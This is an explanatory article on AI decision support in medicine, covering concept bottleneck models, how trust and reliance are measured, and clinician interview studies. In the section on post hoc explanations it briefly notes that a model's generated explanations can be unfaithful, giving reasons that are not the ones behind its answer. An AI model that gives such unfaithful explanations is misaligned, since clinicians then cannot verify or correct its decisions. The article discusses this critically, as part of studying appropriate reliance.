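# AI decision support for clinicians: clinical findings, final diagnoses and safe reliance

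## The two outputs, and how trust in them is measured

Clinical decision support is software that takes in patient data and returns information to help a clinician decide what to do. Many such systems return only an answer. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes one that also reports what it detected. The system takes a dermoscopic image, a magnified photograph of a skin lesion, and distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from nevi, or ordinary moles. A neural network first checks the image against a list of visual criteria that dermatologists already use, such as grey patterns, thick branched lines, blood vessels of several shapes, and black dots at the edge of the lesion. If the network detects at least two melanoma criteria, the system diagnoses melanoma; otherwise, it diagnoses nevus.

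Each of those criteria is a *concept*, a named clinical finding that a model reports as a step toward its answer. The diagnosis is the *label*, the model's final output. In other systems, the label may be a risk score or a recommended action. On a knee X-ray, "joint space narrowing" would be a concept and the grade of arthritis would be the label.

How useful each output is depends on who uses it. A dermatologist who reads the finding "grey patterns" can look for grey in the lesion. A general practitioner deciding whether to refer the patient may never have learnt to recognise the pattern, and may find the diagnosis more useful. Developers and patients have other needs.

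### From findings to a diagnosis

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave this kind of design its name, though the idea is older. A concept bottleneck model consists of two functions. The function g maps the input x, say the pixels of an image, to a list of concept values c. The function f maps those values to the label y. So c = g(x) and y = f(c), or in one line:

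y = f(g(x))

The list c is the bottleneck. f has no other access to the image, so the pixels can affect the label only through the concepts. In Koh and colleagues' knee example, g turns an X-ray into ten graded findings, and f turns those findings into a severity grade.

In the melanoma system, f is a rule that anyone could apply by hand, which answers "melanoma" if two or more melanoma criteria are present. Chanda and colleagues chose two because it best balanced catching melanomas against wrongly flagging moles. The rule also resembles a checklist already in clinical use. More often, f is also learned in training. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, fit it as a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the concepts into a probability.

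Building such a model takes examples that carry concept annotations as well as labels. For the melanoma system, 14 dermatologists annotated 3,611 images. (A new patient's image needs no annotation; the model predicts the concepts itself.) Developers can then train g and f separately, or train g first and fit f to its output, or train both at once by minimising a single sum:

error on the label + λ × error on the concepts

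The number λ sets how much weight the concepts get in training. As λ approaches zero, training stops pushing the model to get the findings right, and the model becomes an ordinary network with clinical names attached to some of its internal values. A milder, related problem is leakage, where concept values carry information about the label beyond what their names describe.

Because f works from c alone, a user can correct a concept and have the model recompute the label, which is called an *intervention*. Suppose the melanoma model detects grey patterns and black dots at the periphery, but the dermatologist thinks the dots are specks of dirt. Setting that concept to "absent" lowers the count from two to one and changes the label from melanoma to nevus. The edit changes only a value inside the model, and a concept does not have to cause the disease for a correction to help. Koh and colleagues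 imagine a swelling that accompanies arthritis but does not cause it. The model can still use the swelling to predict the grade, so correcting its value still improves the prediction.

A screen that lists findings next to a diagnosis doesn't prove that the system has a bottleneck. A network can predict both separately from the same image, and then changing a finding doesn't change the diagnosis. Even in the melanoma display, only the criteria named in the text come from the step that feeds the rule. The outlines on the lesion come from a heat map. The display also shows only the criteria that the network detected with high confidence, or the most confident one if none meets that threshold. So if a melanoma diagnosis rests on two weak detections, the clinician would apparently see only one of them.

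Other systems have no concepts to show. A label-only model predicts the diagnosis directly from the image and displays it, perhaps with a probability. Developers often add a *post hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces after the model has made its prediction. A heat map colours the regions that most influenced the prediction. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) point out in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* that this shows where the model focused but not what it focused on. A similar-case display retrieves earlier images that resemble the new one and leaves the user to work out how they are similar. Generated text gives reasons in ordinary sentences, but Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that such explanations can be unfaithful, meaning that the stated reasons are not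 the ones behind the answer.

### Trust and reliance

Developers often justify showing the findings by saying that clinicians will trust the system more. That claim is ambiguous, because in everyday speech "trust" covers both what people feel about a tool and what they do with it. The standard definition of trust comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of work on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar systems. It describes trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve the person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *Reliance*, by contrast, is a behavior, measured by how far the system's output changes what the person decides.

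Trust influences whether people rely on a system but does not determine it. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A clinician who doubts a system may still rely on it because nothing better is available. A rise in trust is therefore weak evidence of a rise in reliance, and a rise in either does not mean that decisions have improved.

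Researchers usually measure trust by asking participants about it. Chanda and colleagues had clinicians rate their trust in the system's decision on each image from 1 to 10. Bogani and colleagues averaged eight questionnaire items that participants answered once, after the last case. Case-by-case ratings can show trust falling when the system makes a visible error and recovering on the next image, changes that a single rating of the whole system at the end would miss.

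Reliance takes more arithmetic. When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a sonographer judges from an ultrasound image that a foetus is 24 weeks old, sees the model's estimate of 30 weeks, and settles on 27. The weight of advice is (27 − 24) / (30 − 24) = 3/6 = 0.5, meaning that the sonographer moved halfway to the model's estimate. A value of 0 means that the user kept their first estimate, and 1 means that they adopted the model's. A negative value means that they moved away from the model's estimate, and a value above 1 means that they moved past it. The formula is undefined when the user's first estimate equals the model's, because the denominator is zero. Nicolson and colleagues, who used the measure for this task, excluded cases where the two estimates were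 less than a week apart.

There is no halfway point between a diagnosis of melanoma and one of nevus, so researchers count cases instead. The simplest count is agreement, the share of final answers that match the AI's. Ibrahim and colleagues note that this is a poor measure of reliance because it includes every case where the user would have given the same answer anyway. For example, a dermatologist might judge 100 lesions alone, then see the AI's label for each and have the chance to revise. If the two agree on 70 lesions from the start and the dermatologist switches to the AI's answer on 12 of the other 30, agreement is 82 per cent, which looks like heavy reliance. But the *switch fraction*, the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the AI's answer, is 12 out of 30, or 40 per cent.

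Both measures need an answer from clinicians before they see the advice, because if the label is on the screen from the start, nobody knows what they would have said without it. In the study by Nicolson and colleagues, at least a day passed between the unaided estimate and the one made with the model's figure. People do not always give the same answer twice, so some of the change between the estimates may come from the clinician's own inconsistency.

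### When reliance is appropriate

None of these numbers reflects whether the advice was good. *Appropriate reliance* means following the system when it is right, or better than the user, and not otherwise. *Over-reliance* is following it when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See call the same failures with older machines *misuse* and *disuse*. In one case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In a case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' benefit.

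Researchers use different methods to count the cases that fit these definitions. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) sort cases by whether the user's first answer, the AI's advice and the user's final answer were each right or wrong. Here are the same 100 imaginary lesions with the correct diagnoses filled in.

| First answer | AI label | Final answer | Lesions | Judged by the final answer | Judged by the response to a disagreement |
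|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 60 | appropriate | not counted |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 10 | over-reliance | not counted |
| wrong | right | right | 9 | appropriate | correct reliance on the AI |
| wrong | right | wrong | 11 | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | 7 | appropriate | correct self-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | 3 | over-reliance | incorrect reliance on the AI |

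(Two more combinations exist, in which the user abandons an answer that the AI has just confirmed. They are empty here.)

The system was wrong on 20 lesions. Judged by the final answer, the dermatologist over-relied on it for 13 of them, or 65 per cent. But on 10 of those 13 the dermatologist had made the same mistake before seeing any advice, so it is odd to blame the system's influence for them. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer and colleagues, 2023) therefore considers only cases where the user's first answer differs from the AI's, and reports two fractions. The first is how often the user switched to the AI's answer when the user began wrong and the AI was right, which here is 9 out of 20, or 45 per cent. The second is how often the user kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong, which here is 7 out of 10, or 70 per cent. The dermatologist gave up a correct diagnosis after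 seeing the system's advice in only the other 30 per cent.

So the same afternoon's work gives an over-reliance rate of 65 or 30 per cent, depending on which rows go into the count. The narrower count better shows how the advice affected the user. The broader count still matters to the patient, because a second reader who shares all of the system's mistakes won't catch any of them.

An estimate of a foetus's age is almost never exactly right, so Nicolson and colleagues check whether the model's estimate was closer to the truth than the user's first estimate. They count any movement towards the model as reliance. In the earlier example, the sonographer went from 24 weeks to 27 after the model advised 30. If the true age is 29, the model was closer and the move was appropriate. If it is 25, the sonographer was closer and the move was over-reliance. If it is 26, the first estimate was off by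 two weeks and the model's by four, so the move again counts as over-reliance, even though the final estimate is off by only one week. The definition is based on whether the user had reason to move, so a move can count as over-reliance even when it improves the estimate.

All these measures assume a separate piece of advice that the user can accept or reject, an assumption that fits conversation with a language model poorly. The model may give reasons for two diagnoses without recommending either, or the user may accept its reasoning but reject its conclusion. Its early replies may also shape the user's later questions. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the output users adopt over a whole session, how often they check it, and the eventual outcomes.

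Studies of diagnosis also report how accurate the final decisions were, but plain accuracy can mislead. About 22 per cent of the lesions in the melanoma system's training data were melanomas and 78 per cent were nevi. In a set of 100 lesions with that mix, a reader who called every lesion a nevus would have a plain accuracy of 78 per cent but miss all 22 melanomas. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the percentages of diseased and healthy cases that the reader judges correctly. This reader's would be (0 + 100) / 2 = 50 per cent, the score expected from tossing a coin. A reader who correctly identified 18 of the 22 melanomas and 60 of the 78 nevi would also have a plain accuracy of 78 per cent, but a balanced accuracy of about 79 per cent, the average of 82 and 77.

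A gain in accuracy or balanced accuracy does not establish appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis observe that users of a highly accurate system can improve their results simply by complying with it. In the imaginary session, the dermatologist was right on 70 lesions alone and on 76 with advice, while the system alone was right on 80. Copying every label would have produced four more correct diagnoses, but the dermatologist would never have overruled a wrong label.

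## What clinicians say they need

In *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni and colleagues reported that clinicians wanted to know which features of a patient's data drive a model's output. Researchers have since asked clinicians in several countries what they need, often while showing them a prototype or mock-up. Many of these tools work from patient records rather than images, which limits how far the answers apply to concepts predicted from images. Entries in a record, such as viral load, already have clinical names but pixels don't, so the nearest equivalent in an image-based system is a concept such as "grey patterns". However, that concept is itself a prediction and may be wrong, whereas viral load is measured by a laboratory.

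### What clinicians want from the findings

Clinicians mostly want to compare the model's reasons with their own. Wu, Vera and colleagues interviewed 16 HIV care staff at a South Carolina clinic, including physicians, pharmacists, nurses and social workers, for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026). The participants also thought aloud as they used a prototype showing three fictional patients at low, medium and high risk of viral failure, which is when treatment stops suppressing the virus. They looked first for the viral load and the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV attacks, because they already use these numbers to judge whether treatment is working.

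Wu and colleagues describe a general pattern in which clinicians wanted an explanation when they disagreed with the tool's score, but the paper quotes only one participant on this. That participant would open the explanation if the tool rated a patient as high risk and they would have said moderate or low, but probably wouldn't bother if the two ratings matched.

Looking at the findings only after a disagreement saves time, but it leaves errors shared by the dermatologist and the system unexamined. In the imaginary session with 100 lesions, the system was wrong on 20, and the dermatologist had already made the same mistake on 10 of those. The dermatologist would not look at the findings for those 10 lesions, so half of the system's errors would go unchecked.

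In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study of 14 clinicians in Australian critical care, participants also said that their need for explanations varies. Six said it depends on how complex the case is. A nurse saw less need for an explanation when the system recommends a bed for a patient than when it diagnoses pneumonia, which can resemble other lung disease. Two participants thought that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do. In *Toward Explainable AI-Supported Clinical Reasoning Education*, Hellmann, Weitz and colleagues (2026) found similar views among final-year medical students at one centre, who wanted explanations in layers and a clear statement of the system's limits.

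The Australian interviews also covered cases where two explanation methods produce different explanations of the same prediction. A senior neonatal doctor preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth", and seven participants wanted explanations that fit their own mental model. Choosing this way is risky because the explanation that best matches the doctor's view may not best describe what the model did, and a doctor who has misread the case will prefer an explanation that repeats the misreading. However, four participants said that a plausible explanation could either reinforce their view or challenge it.

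Familiar formats also help. For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic that treats depression, panic disorder and phobias. The psychologists worked through invented patient records with a model that uses intake questionnaires to estimate a probability for each of four treatments. The screen showed which features counted for and against a prediction, much as the psychologists weigh a case themselves. It also presented the reasons in a form resembling the total scores of clinical questionnaires. These totals are the closest thing to concepts in any of the interview studies, because they summarise many raw answers under a name clinicians already know.

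Most health professionals in a small study in Bangladesh also preferred a combined display. *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026) reports that 10 of the 14 who assessed a tool for estimating risk in pregnancy preferred explanations that combined readable rules with a breakdown of how much each input contributed to the result.

Some clinicians in the HIV study wanted to act on the findings as well as check them. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from a lack of transport, they would fix that first. Another imagined a 67 per cent risk of failure split into shares for drug use, missed medication and homelessness, and would have asked social work to look for housing. The prototype's explanations can't support that reasoning by themselves. They came from LIME, which estimates how much each input influenced the model's prediction for one patient. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence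 for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* points out that a contribution to a model's output does not identify a cause or an effective treatment. The same is true of concepts, since a finding can help predict a disease without causing it.

Homelessness may well cause missed doses, and the clinicians had good reasons to think so from their work with patients. One explained that a patient without an address has nowhere to receive medication. But they complained that the prototype lacked much of this social information, including details of housing and income. One also wanted to know how old an entry such as drug use was, since it might be years out of date. Seeing what is missing from a list of findings can therefore be useful. If a clinician knows that a patient lost their home last week, and the reasons given for a low risk score don't mention housing, the clinician has grounds to set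 the score aside.

Physicians may also value such a check for legal reasons. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems (2025)* draws on interviews with 10 physicians, who expected errors from both the design of AI systems and physicians' use of them. They still regarded their own clinical judgement as the best protection. For physicians who take that view, a finding is more useful if they can apply their own judgement to it.

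### What they want from the label

Clinicians' requests about the final output mainly concern what to do next. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing work, while the experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance figures. When judging a system's worth, the clinicians valued new insights that suited the context, and the experts gave priority to performance metrics.

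One HIV clinician said they could already assess risk from the viral load, so a risk score repeated what they knew. "I need something to intervene on," the clinician said. Prescribers wanted treatment suggestions, while support staff thought more about coordinating care. Several participants wanted something to show patients, such as a graph of what happens to the viral load when a patient stops taking their medicine.

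A label also needs a time frame to convey urgency. The HIV prototype's model predicts viral failure over the next four months, but the coloured bar on the screen didn't show that period. A high risk within four months might warrant a phone call this week, whereas the same risk over several years might be left until the next appointment. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the omission made the score harder to act on.

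Clinicians may trust AI less in emergency and intensive care, where patients are often very sick. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and interviewed 11. In the survey, 75 per cent said they would trust AI recommendations for a stable ward patient, compared with 47 per cent for a deteriorating patient, 44 per cent for a critically ill patient in intensive care and 44 per cent for an emergency patient without a diagnosis.

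A small exercise in the same study complicates that result. Five prescribers considered possible AI advice for a patient with septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were sceptical of help with the first fluids and antibiotics, where standard protocols already guide the choice, and more open to help with later, harder decisions, such as which drug to use to raise blood pressure. AI advice may be more useful for these harder decisions but also harder to trust, because clinicians have more to fear from bad advice. With only five participants, the exercise can only suggest this.

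Most participants in the Emory interviews also wanted evidence that a recommended action works, which is distinct from clinical findings and explanations of the model's workings. When they compared mock alerts that advised changing a patient's intravenous fluid, seven of the 11 preferred a fuller explanation with a link to the supporting study over a short recommendation. A list of concepts can support a model's diagnosis of sepsis without providing evidence about which fluid is better.

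In the Danish interviews, the main concern about the label was how certain it was. For each treatment, the interface drew a violin plot, whose width shows how the model's estimates are distributed. A narrow peak means the estimate is fairly certain, and a wide, flat shape means it isn't. Two patients could both have an estimated 70 per cent probability for depression treatment, one with estimates clustered between 65 and 75 per cent and the other with estimates spread from 40 to 95. A percentage alone would hide that difference. The psychologists liked the plots because they expected some cases to be ambiguous, but they would trust the model only for low-risk work, such as screening before the clinical interview, and only with safety measures such as a flag for suicide risk.

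Patients may want something different from these systems than clinicians do. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* describes two experiments in which potential patients read about imaginary consultations. When the physician used AI while making the decision, participants trusted the decision less if the AI had suggested a diagnosis than if it had supplied only analyses or visualisations. Some feared that a wrong suggestion would bias the physician. The result gives some support to showing physicians material to interpret before, or instead of, a diagnosis, although the analyses were not necessarily named findings.

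*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, another scenario study, compared the explanations that physicians and patients prefer. Physicians and people standing in for patients both valued causal and mechanistic explanations, which describe what produces a disease and how. The patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for the answer to change. A concept bottleneck model can produce a version of these through intervention. In the melanoma example, setting "black dots at the periphery" to absent changed the label to nevus. A patient can learn from this what would change the model's answer, but not what would have prevented the disease.

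### Whether explanations matter more than accuracy

In the Emory survey, 79 per cent of respondents agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases their trust, while only 47 per cent agreed that AI provides reliable insights. Darla and colleagues take this gap as a sign that trust depends on transparency rather than on assumed reliability. The comparison is too weak to support this conclusion, because the first statement is about the effect of understanding a system and the second is about how good AI is. Somebody could agree with the first and reject the second, and understanding an unreliable system better ought to reduce that person's trust.

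All 57 respondents also rated transparency as important or very important. But they didn't have to give up anything for it, such as speed or accuracy, so their answers are a poor guide to their priorities. The Romanian survey in *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry* has the same weakness. In that survey, 87.8 per cent of respondents said they would not trust an AI recommendation if they could not verify its reasoning, and the answers did not differ significantly between professional groups.

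Vignette studies can separate the influences better, because researchers vary the details in a short description of an imaginary situation to see which ones change people's answers. Ríos-Díaz and colleagues (2026) used this method with 275 health professionals in Spain. In their analysis of trust ratings, the coefficient was 0.63 for explainability and 0.10 for stated accuracy.

A coefficient of this kind is the average change in the rating when one detail of the vignette moves up one step and the others stay the same. Suppose the ratings are in points and a system with no explanation averages 3.00. A coefficient of 0.63 for adding an explanation would mean the same system averages 3.63 with one. One step up in stated accuracy would raise the average only from 3.00 to 3.10. The 0.63 is not a percentage of clinicians and doesn't measure how many would follow the advice.

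The size of a coefficient depends on the size of the change it measures, so these two do not show that explanations matter six times as much as accuracy. Going from no explanation to a full one is a large change, while going from 90 to 92 per cent accuracy is a small one. An increase from 60 to 95 per cent might have a much larger effect. An accuracy figure in a vignette also influences clinicians less than experience does, because clinicians who work with a system that is wrong four times in ten will see its errors.

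When asked directly, another group of Spanish professionals gave a different order, ranking clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in trust. For *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six professionals and collected questionnaires from 41. The participants still consistently asked for explanations to support their own work. *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care*, a qualitative study of health professionals, also identifies accuracy and reliability as the core conditions of trust, and finds that trust falls sharply after errors or confusing output.

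The two Spanish results can both be true, because a direct ranking records what people think should matter to them, while a vignette records what changes their rating. Most professionals would probably say that a validated system deserves more trust than an eloquent one, but a vivid explanation is easier to judge than an abstract accuracy figure. "Clinical validation" also means more than a stated percentage, since it matters who tested the system and on which patients. Kelly and colleagues make a related distinction between *intrinsic* trust, which comes from seeing that a model's reasoning makes sense, and *extrinsic* trust, which comes from its track record. The psychologists in their study wanted both. They liked the explanations and also asked for continuing evaluation data.

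*AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, a smaller vignette study, found no sign that ratings of explainability and trustworthiness rise together. Its 68 clinicians each assessed one of three imaginary systems. Average explainability ratings differed significantly, ranging from 3.92 for a triage system to 4.54 for one called OncoGuide, but trustworthiness ratings did not. The study was too small to detect anything but fairly large effects, and the systems differed in more than their explanations, so the result is weak evidence against Ríos-Díaz and colleagues' finding.

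### From stated preferences to behaviour

None of these answers shows that clinicians would rely on a system appropriately. The HIV prototype, for example, could not have tested this, because no model had calculated its risk levels from the patients on the screen. The levels were fixed illustrations, as the researchers told participants, so there was no right or wrong decision about whether to follow them. Clinicians in such a study who say that seeing the reasons would help them catch mistakes are predicting their own behaviour.

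Working conditions are one reason to doubt the prediction. The same Emory clinicians who unanimously wanted transparency rated avoiding workflow disruption highest among the implementation factors, at 4.47 out of 5. Clinicians have time to read an explanation during an interview but may not during a night shift. Also, 35 of the 57 had never used AI in clinical practice, so they were judging something they knew mainly by reputation.

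Cadena-Yanez and colleagues recruited by email in Navarra, a region of northern Spain, and they warn in their presentation of the study that this may have attracted professionals who were already interested in AI. Several of the Emory researchers were involved in the trial that supplied the alerts, and they acknowledge that this could have led them to present such tools favourably.

People can also like explanations without trusting the system. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, a systematic review, describes interviews by Naiseh and colleagues with 16 physicians and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs. The participants saw five types of explanation, including similar examples, counterfactuals and statements of confidence. They generally liked the explanations but remained sceptical and lacked trust. More trust does not necessarily lead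 to better decisions either. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, an experiment with 22 clinicians diagnosing lung disease, the format of the explanation was associated with trust but had no detectable effect on diagnostic accuracy.

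## Why a finding may be easier to check than a diagnosis

The argument for showing concepts is that clinicians who can check the findings behind a diagnosis will catch more of the system's mistakes. It doesn't depend on clinicians liking or trusting the concepts. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the stronger and more general claim that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, this matters more than whether the explanation faithfully describes how the model works.

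If an AI system reports only that a maze has a route from entrance to exit, the user must either believe it or solve the maze. If the system also draws the route, the user can trace it in seconds to see whether it crosses a wall. A route that crosses no walls confirms the system's answer. If the route does cross a wall, it is wrong, but the maze may still have another route.

A diagnosis of melanoma on a screen is like the bare "yes". The finding "grey patterns" is closer to the drawn route, since a dermatologist can look for it. For the comparison to hold, the clinician must be able to see the finding, know how it bears on the diagnosis, and have time to look. (The model's findings must also be accurate and drive its diagnosis, which only tests of the model can establish.)

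### What the clinician must be able to do

Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said they read a chest X-ray and form a preliminary diagnosis, consult the AI's output, and then return to the film to compare. If the system has flagged something unexpected, they can check it by examining that spot again, because the flagged feature is on the film. But if a finding is too faint for the clinician to see, or the clinician never learnt to recognise it, they have to take it on faith. Showing such findings gives the clinician several claims they can't verify instead of one.

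To check a finding, a clinician needs to know what it means as well as see it. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that experienced primary care physicians coped better with the AI's mistakes than less experienced users did. Xu, one of the researchers, explained that an expert can test an explanation against existing knowledge, while a novice may treat it as part of the evidence. Clinicians also deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement.

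Findings rarely settle a diagnosis, even for an expert. Some harmless moles meet the melanoma system's two-criteria rule. A dermatologist who confirms both criteria in such a mole has checked the findings but not the step from findings to diagnosis. Fok and Weld call such a case "plausible but wrong". An answer can also be "right for the wrong reason". For example, a dermatologist might reject a melanoma diagnosis because one of the two reported criteria is actually a speck of dirt, even though the lesion is a melanoma. To avoid this mistake, the dermatologist has to diagnose the lesion from scratch, so the check saves no time.

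Time matters because people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task themselves. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five maze experiments with 731 people. Adding an explanation to the AI's answer did not reduce over-reliance on easy mazes, but it did on harder ones, because checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze. Over-reliance also fell when the explanation was easier to follow and when a correct answer paid more. If these results carry over to clinics, a list of ten findings will not help much if checking it takes as long as reading the image. A busy clinician will probably skip the list and either accept the AI's diagnosis or ignore it.

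### What checking does to accuracy

The possible gain is easy to calculate for a diagnosis with only two answers, such as melanoma or nevus. Suppose the AI is right with probability a. The user rejects its right answers at rate r and its wrong answers at rate s. With two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one means giving the right one, so:

team accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)s

The first term is the share of all cases in which the system is right and the user keeps its answer. The second is the share in which the system is wrong and the user overturns its answer. In the imaginary session with 100 lesions, the system was right on 80, and the dermatologist kept 69 of those answers and rejected 11. The dermatologist also overturned 7 of the 20 wrong answers. The sum is 0.69 + 0.07 = 0.76, which matches the 76 correct diagnoses counted earlier.

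The table below compares three displays of a system that is right 80 per cent of the time. The rates are invented, and the counts are per 100 patients.

| Display | r | s | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers followed | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.10 | 0.40 | 8 | 12 | 0.80 |
| Label with checkable concepts | 0.05 | 0.60 | 4 | 8 | 0.88 |
| Label with persuasive concepts | 0.05 | 0.30 | 4 | 14 | 0.82 |

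With the label alone, the user's overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80. Checkable concepts help the user keep more right answers and overturn more wrong ones, whereas persuasive concepts make every answer more convincing, including the wrong ones. Persuasive concepts raise overall accuracy from 0.80 to 0.82 because the AI is right more often than it is wrong, but they lower the user's accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong from 0.40 to 0.30. This would look like a success in a study that reported only overall accuracy, so the better experiments report accuracy separately for right and wrong AI answers.

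Evidence can have this persuasive effect even when it is meant to invite scrutiny. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment that gave physicians a language model's recommendations with or without citations. Some citations supported the recommendation, while others only matched its topic or contradicted it. The paper concludes that a displayed source can take the place of checking.

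The table also shows why the amount of reliance is a poor guide to its quality. The user follows the AI for 84 patients out of 100 both with the label alone and with checkable concepts. The eight extra correct diagnoses with concepts come entirely from choosing better which 16 to reject. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which the AI is right 66.7 per cent of the time and users follow it 66.7 per cent of the time. The team's accuracy can then range from 33.3 per cent, if users reject only right answers, to 100 per cent, if they reject only wrong ones.

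Rearranging the formula gives the condition for a team to beat the AI working alone:

s / r > a / (1 − a)

For a system that is right 80 per cent of the time, the right-hand side is 4, so the user must reject wrong answers at more than four times the rate of right ones. With the label alone, the ratio is exactly 4, so the team does no better than the AI. For a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, the ratio must exceed 19, so clinicians have to become much more selective as systems improve if their checking is to add anything.

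### When a missed disease costs more than a false alarm

Accuracy gives every error the same weight, but missing a melanoma is usually worse than removing a harmless mole. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assesses decisions by comparing their expected payoff with what a rational decision-maker could achieve on the same task. The payoff can give more weight to a missed disease than to a false alarm.

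Suppose all 20 of the system's wrong labels are melanomas that it called nevi, and every right label that the user rejects belongs to a harmless mole. A user who follows a wrong label then misses a cancer, and one who rejects a right label raises a false alarm. If a miss counts as 10 points of harm and a false alarm as 1, the total for the label alone is 12 × 10 + 8 = 128 points per 100 patients, compared with 84 for checkable concepts and 144 for persuasive concepts. The persuasive display therefore leads to more correct diagnoses than the label alone, but also to more harm. In this example, that is true whenever a miss is more than twice as harmful as a false alarm.

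The result reverses if the system makes the opposite mistake. Suppose the system's only errors are labelling harmless moles as melanoma, and the correct labels that users reject are all melanoma. The loss is then 92 points with the label alone, 54 with persuasive concepts and 48 with checkable concepts. A hospital therefore needs to know which way a system tends to err before it can judge whether a more convincing display is dangerous.

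### Correcting a finding

With a concept bottleneck model, the clinician can also correct a finding. Suppose the model computes the label by logistic regression from three concepts, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent:

score = −1.0 + 1.2A + 0.9B + 0.4C

probability of disease = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

If the model detects only A, the score is 0.2 and the probability of disease is 0.55, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the label is "disease". The clinician looks for A, decides it isn't there and sets it to 0. The score then falls to −1.0 and the probability to 0.27, and the label changes to "no disease".

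The same correction can have less effect for another patient. If the model detects all three concepts, the probability is 0.82. Removing A lowers it only to 0.57, which leaves the label unchanged, and removing C lowers it to 0.75. A clinician who has time to check only one finding should therefore usually check A, unless they have a particular reason to doubt another.

Changing a concept helps only if the clinician is right about it. If the model correctly detects a concept that the clinician overlooks, the clinician's change can turn a right diagnosis into a wrong one. The clinician also can't enter a fact that the model has no concept for. If a patient mentions that the lesion has doubled in size in a month, and growth is not among the concepts, the clinician can account for it only by overruling the model's diagnosis directly.

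### Interpretable models or better validation

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* for building models that people can understand from the start. A black box is a model whose reasoning people can't follow, and Rudin thinks explaining one after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad practice. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* also warns about post hoc explanations, but distinguishes them from interpretable models, whose workings are known in advance for every input.

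A concept bottleneck model only partly meets Rudin's standard. Its final step may be a simple rule, but a neural network usually detects the findings, and nobody can read how it recognised "grey patterns". The dermatologist has to make up for that by looking for the grey, so it matters that the finding is visible.

The main objection to Rudin is that interpretability may reduce accuracy. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 publications and finds no consensus on whether clinical AI must be explainable. It argues that explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms, so the best explainable one can at most equal the best overall. Defenders of Rudin's position reply that many of the black boxes that seem strongest have learnt the quirks of their test data, and that interpretable models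 may perform more consistently in new settings.

Blackman and Veerapen's point is logically sound, but it doesn't establish how much accuracy is lost, and the loss could be zero. Their comparison also leaves out the models' users. Suppose a black box is right 85 per cent of the time, and users respond to it at the label-only rates in the table. Team accuracy is then 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.825. The less accurate model does better, at 0.88, if its concepts are checkable, but slightly worse, at 0.82, if they are merely persuasive. So whether to give up some accuracy for concepts depends on whether clinicians can check them.

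Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, doubt that current explanations can support decisions about individual patients. They prefer rigorous testing of how well a model performs, including on patients from other hospitals. Several writers in Blackman and Veerapen's review defend this priority by comparing AI with medicines. Doctors don't fully know how metformin and many antidepressants work, but they prescribe them because trials show they are effective.

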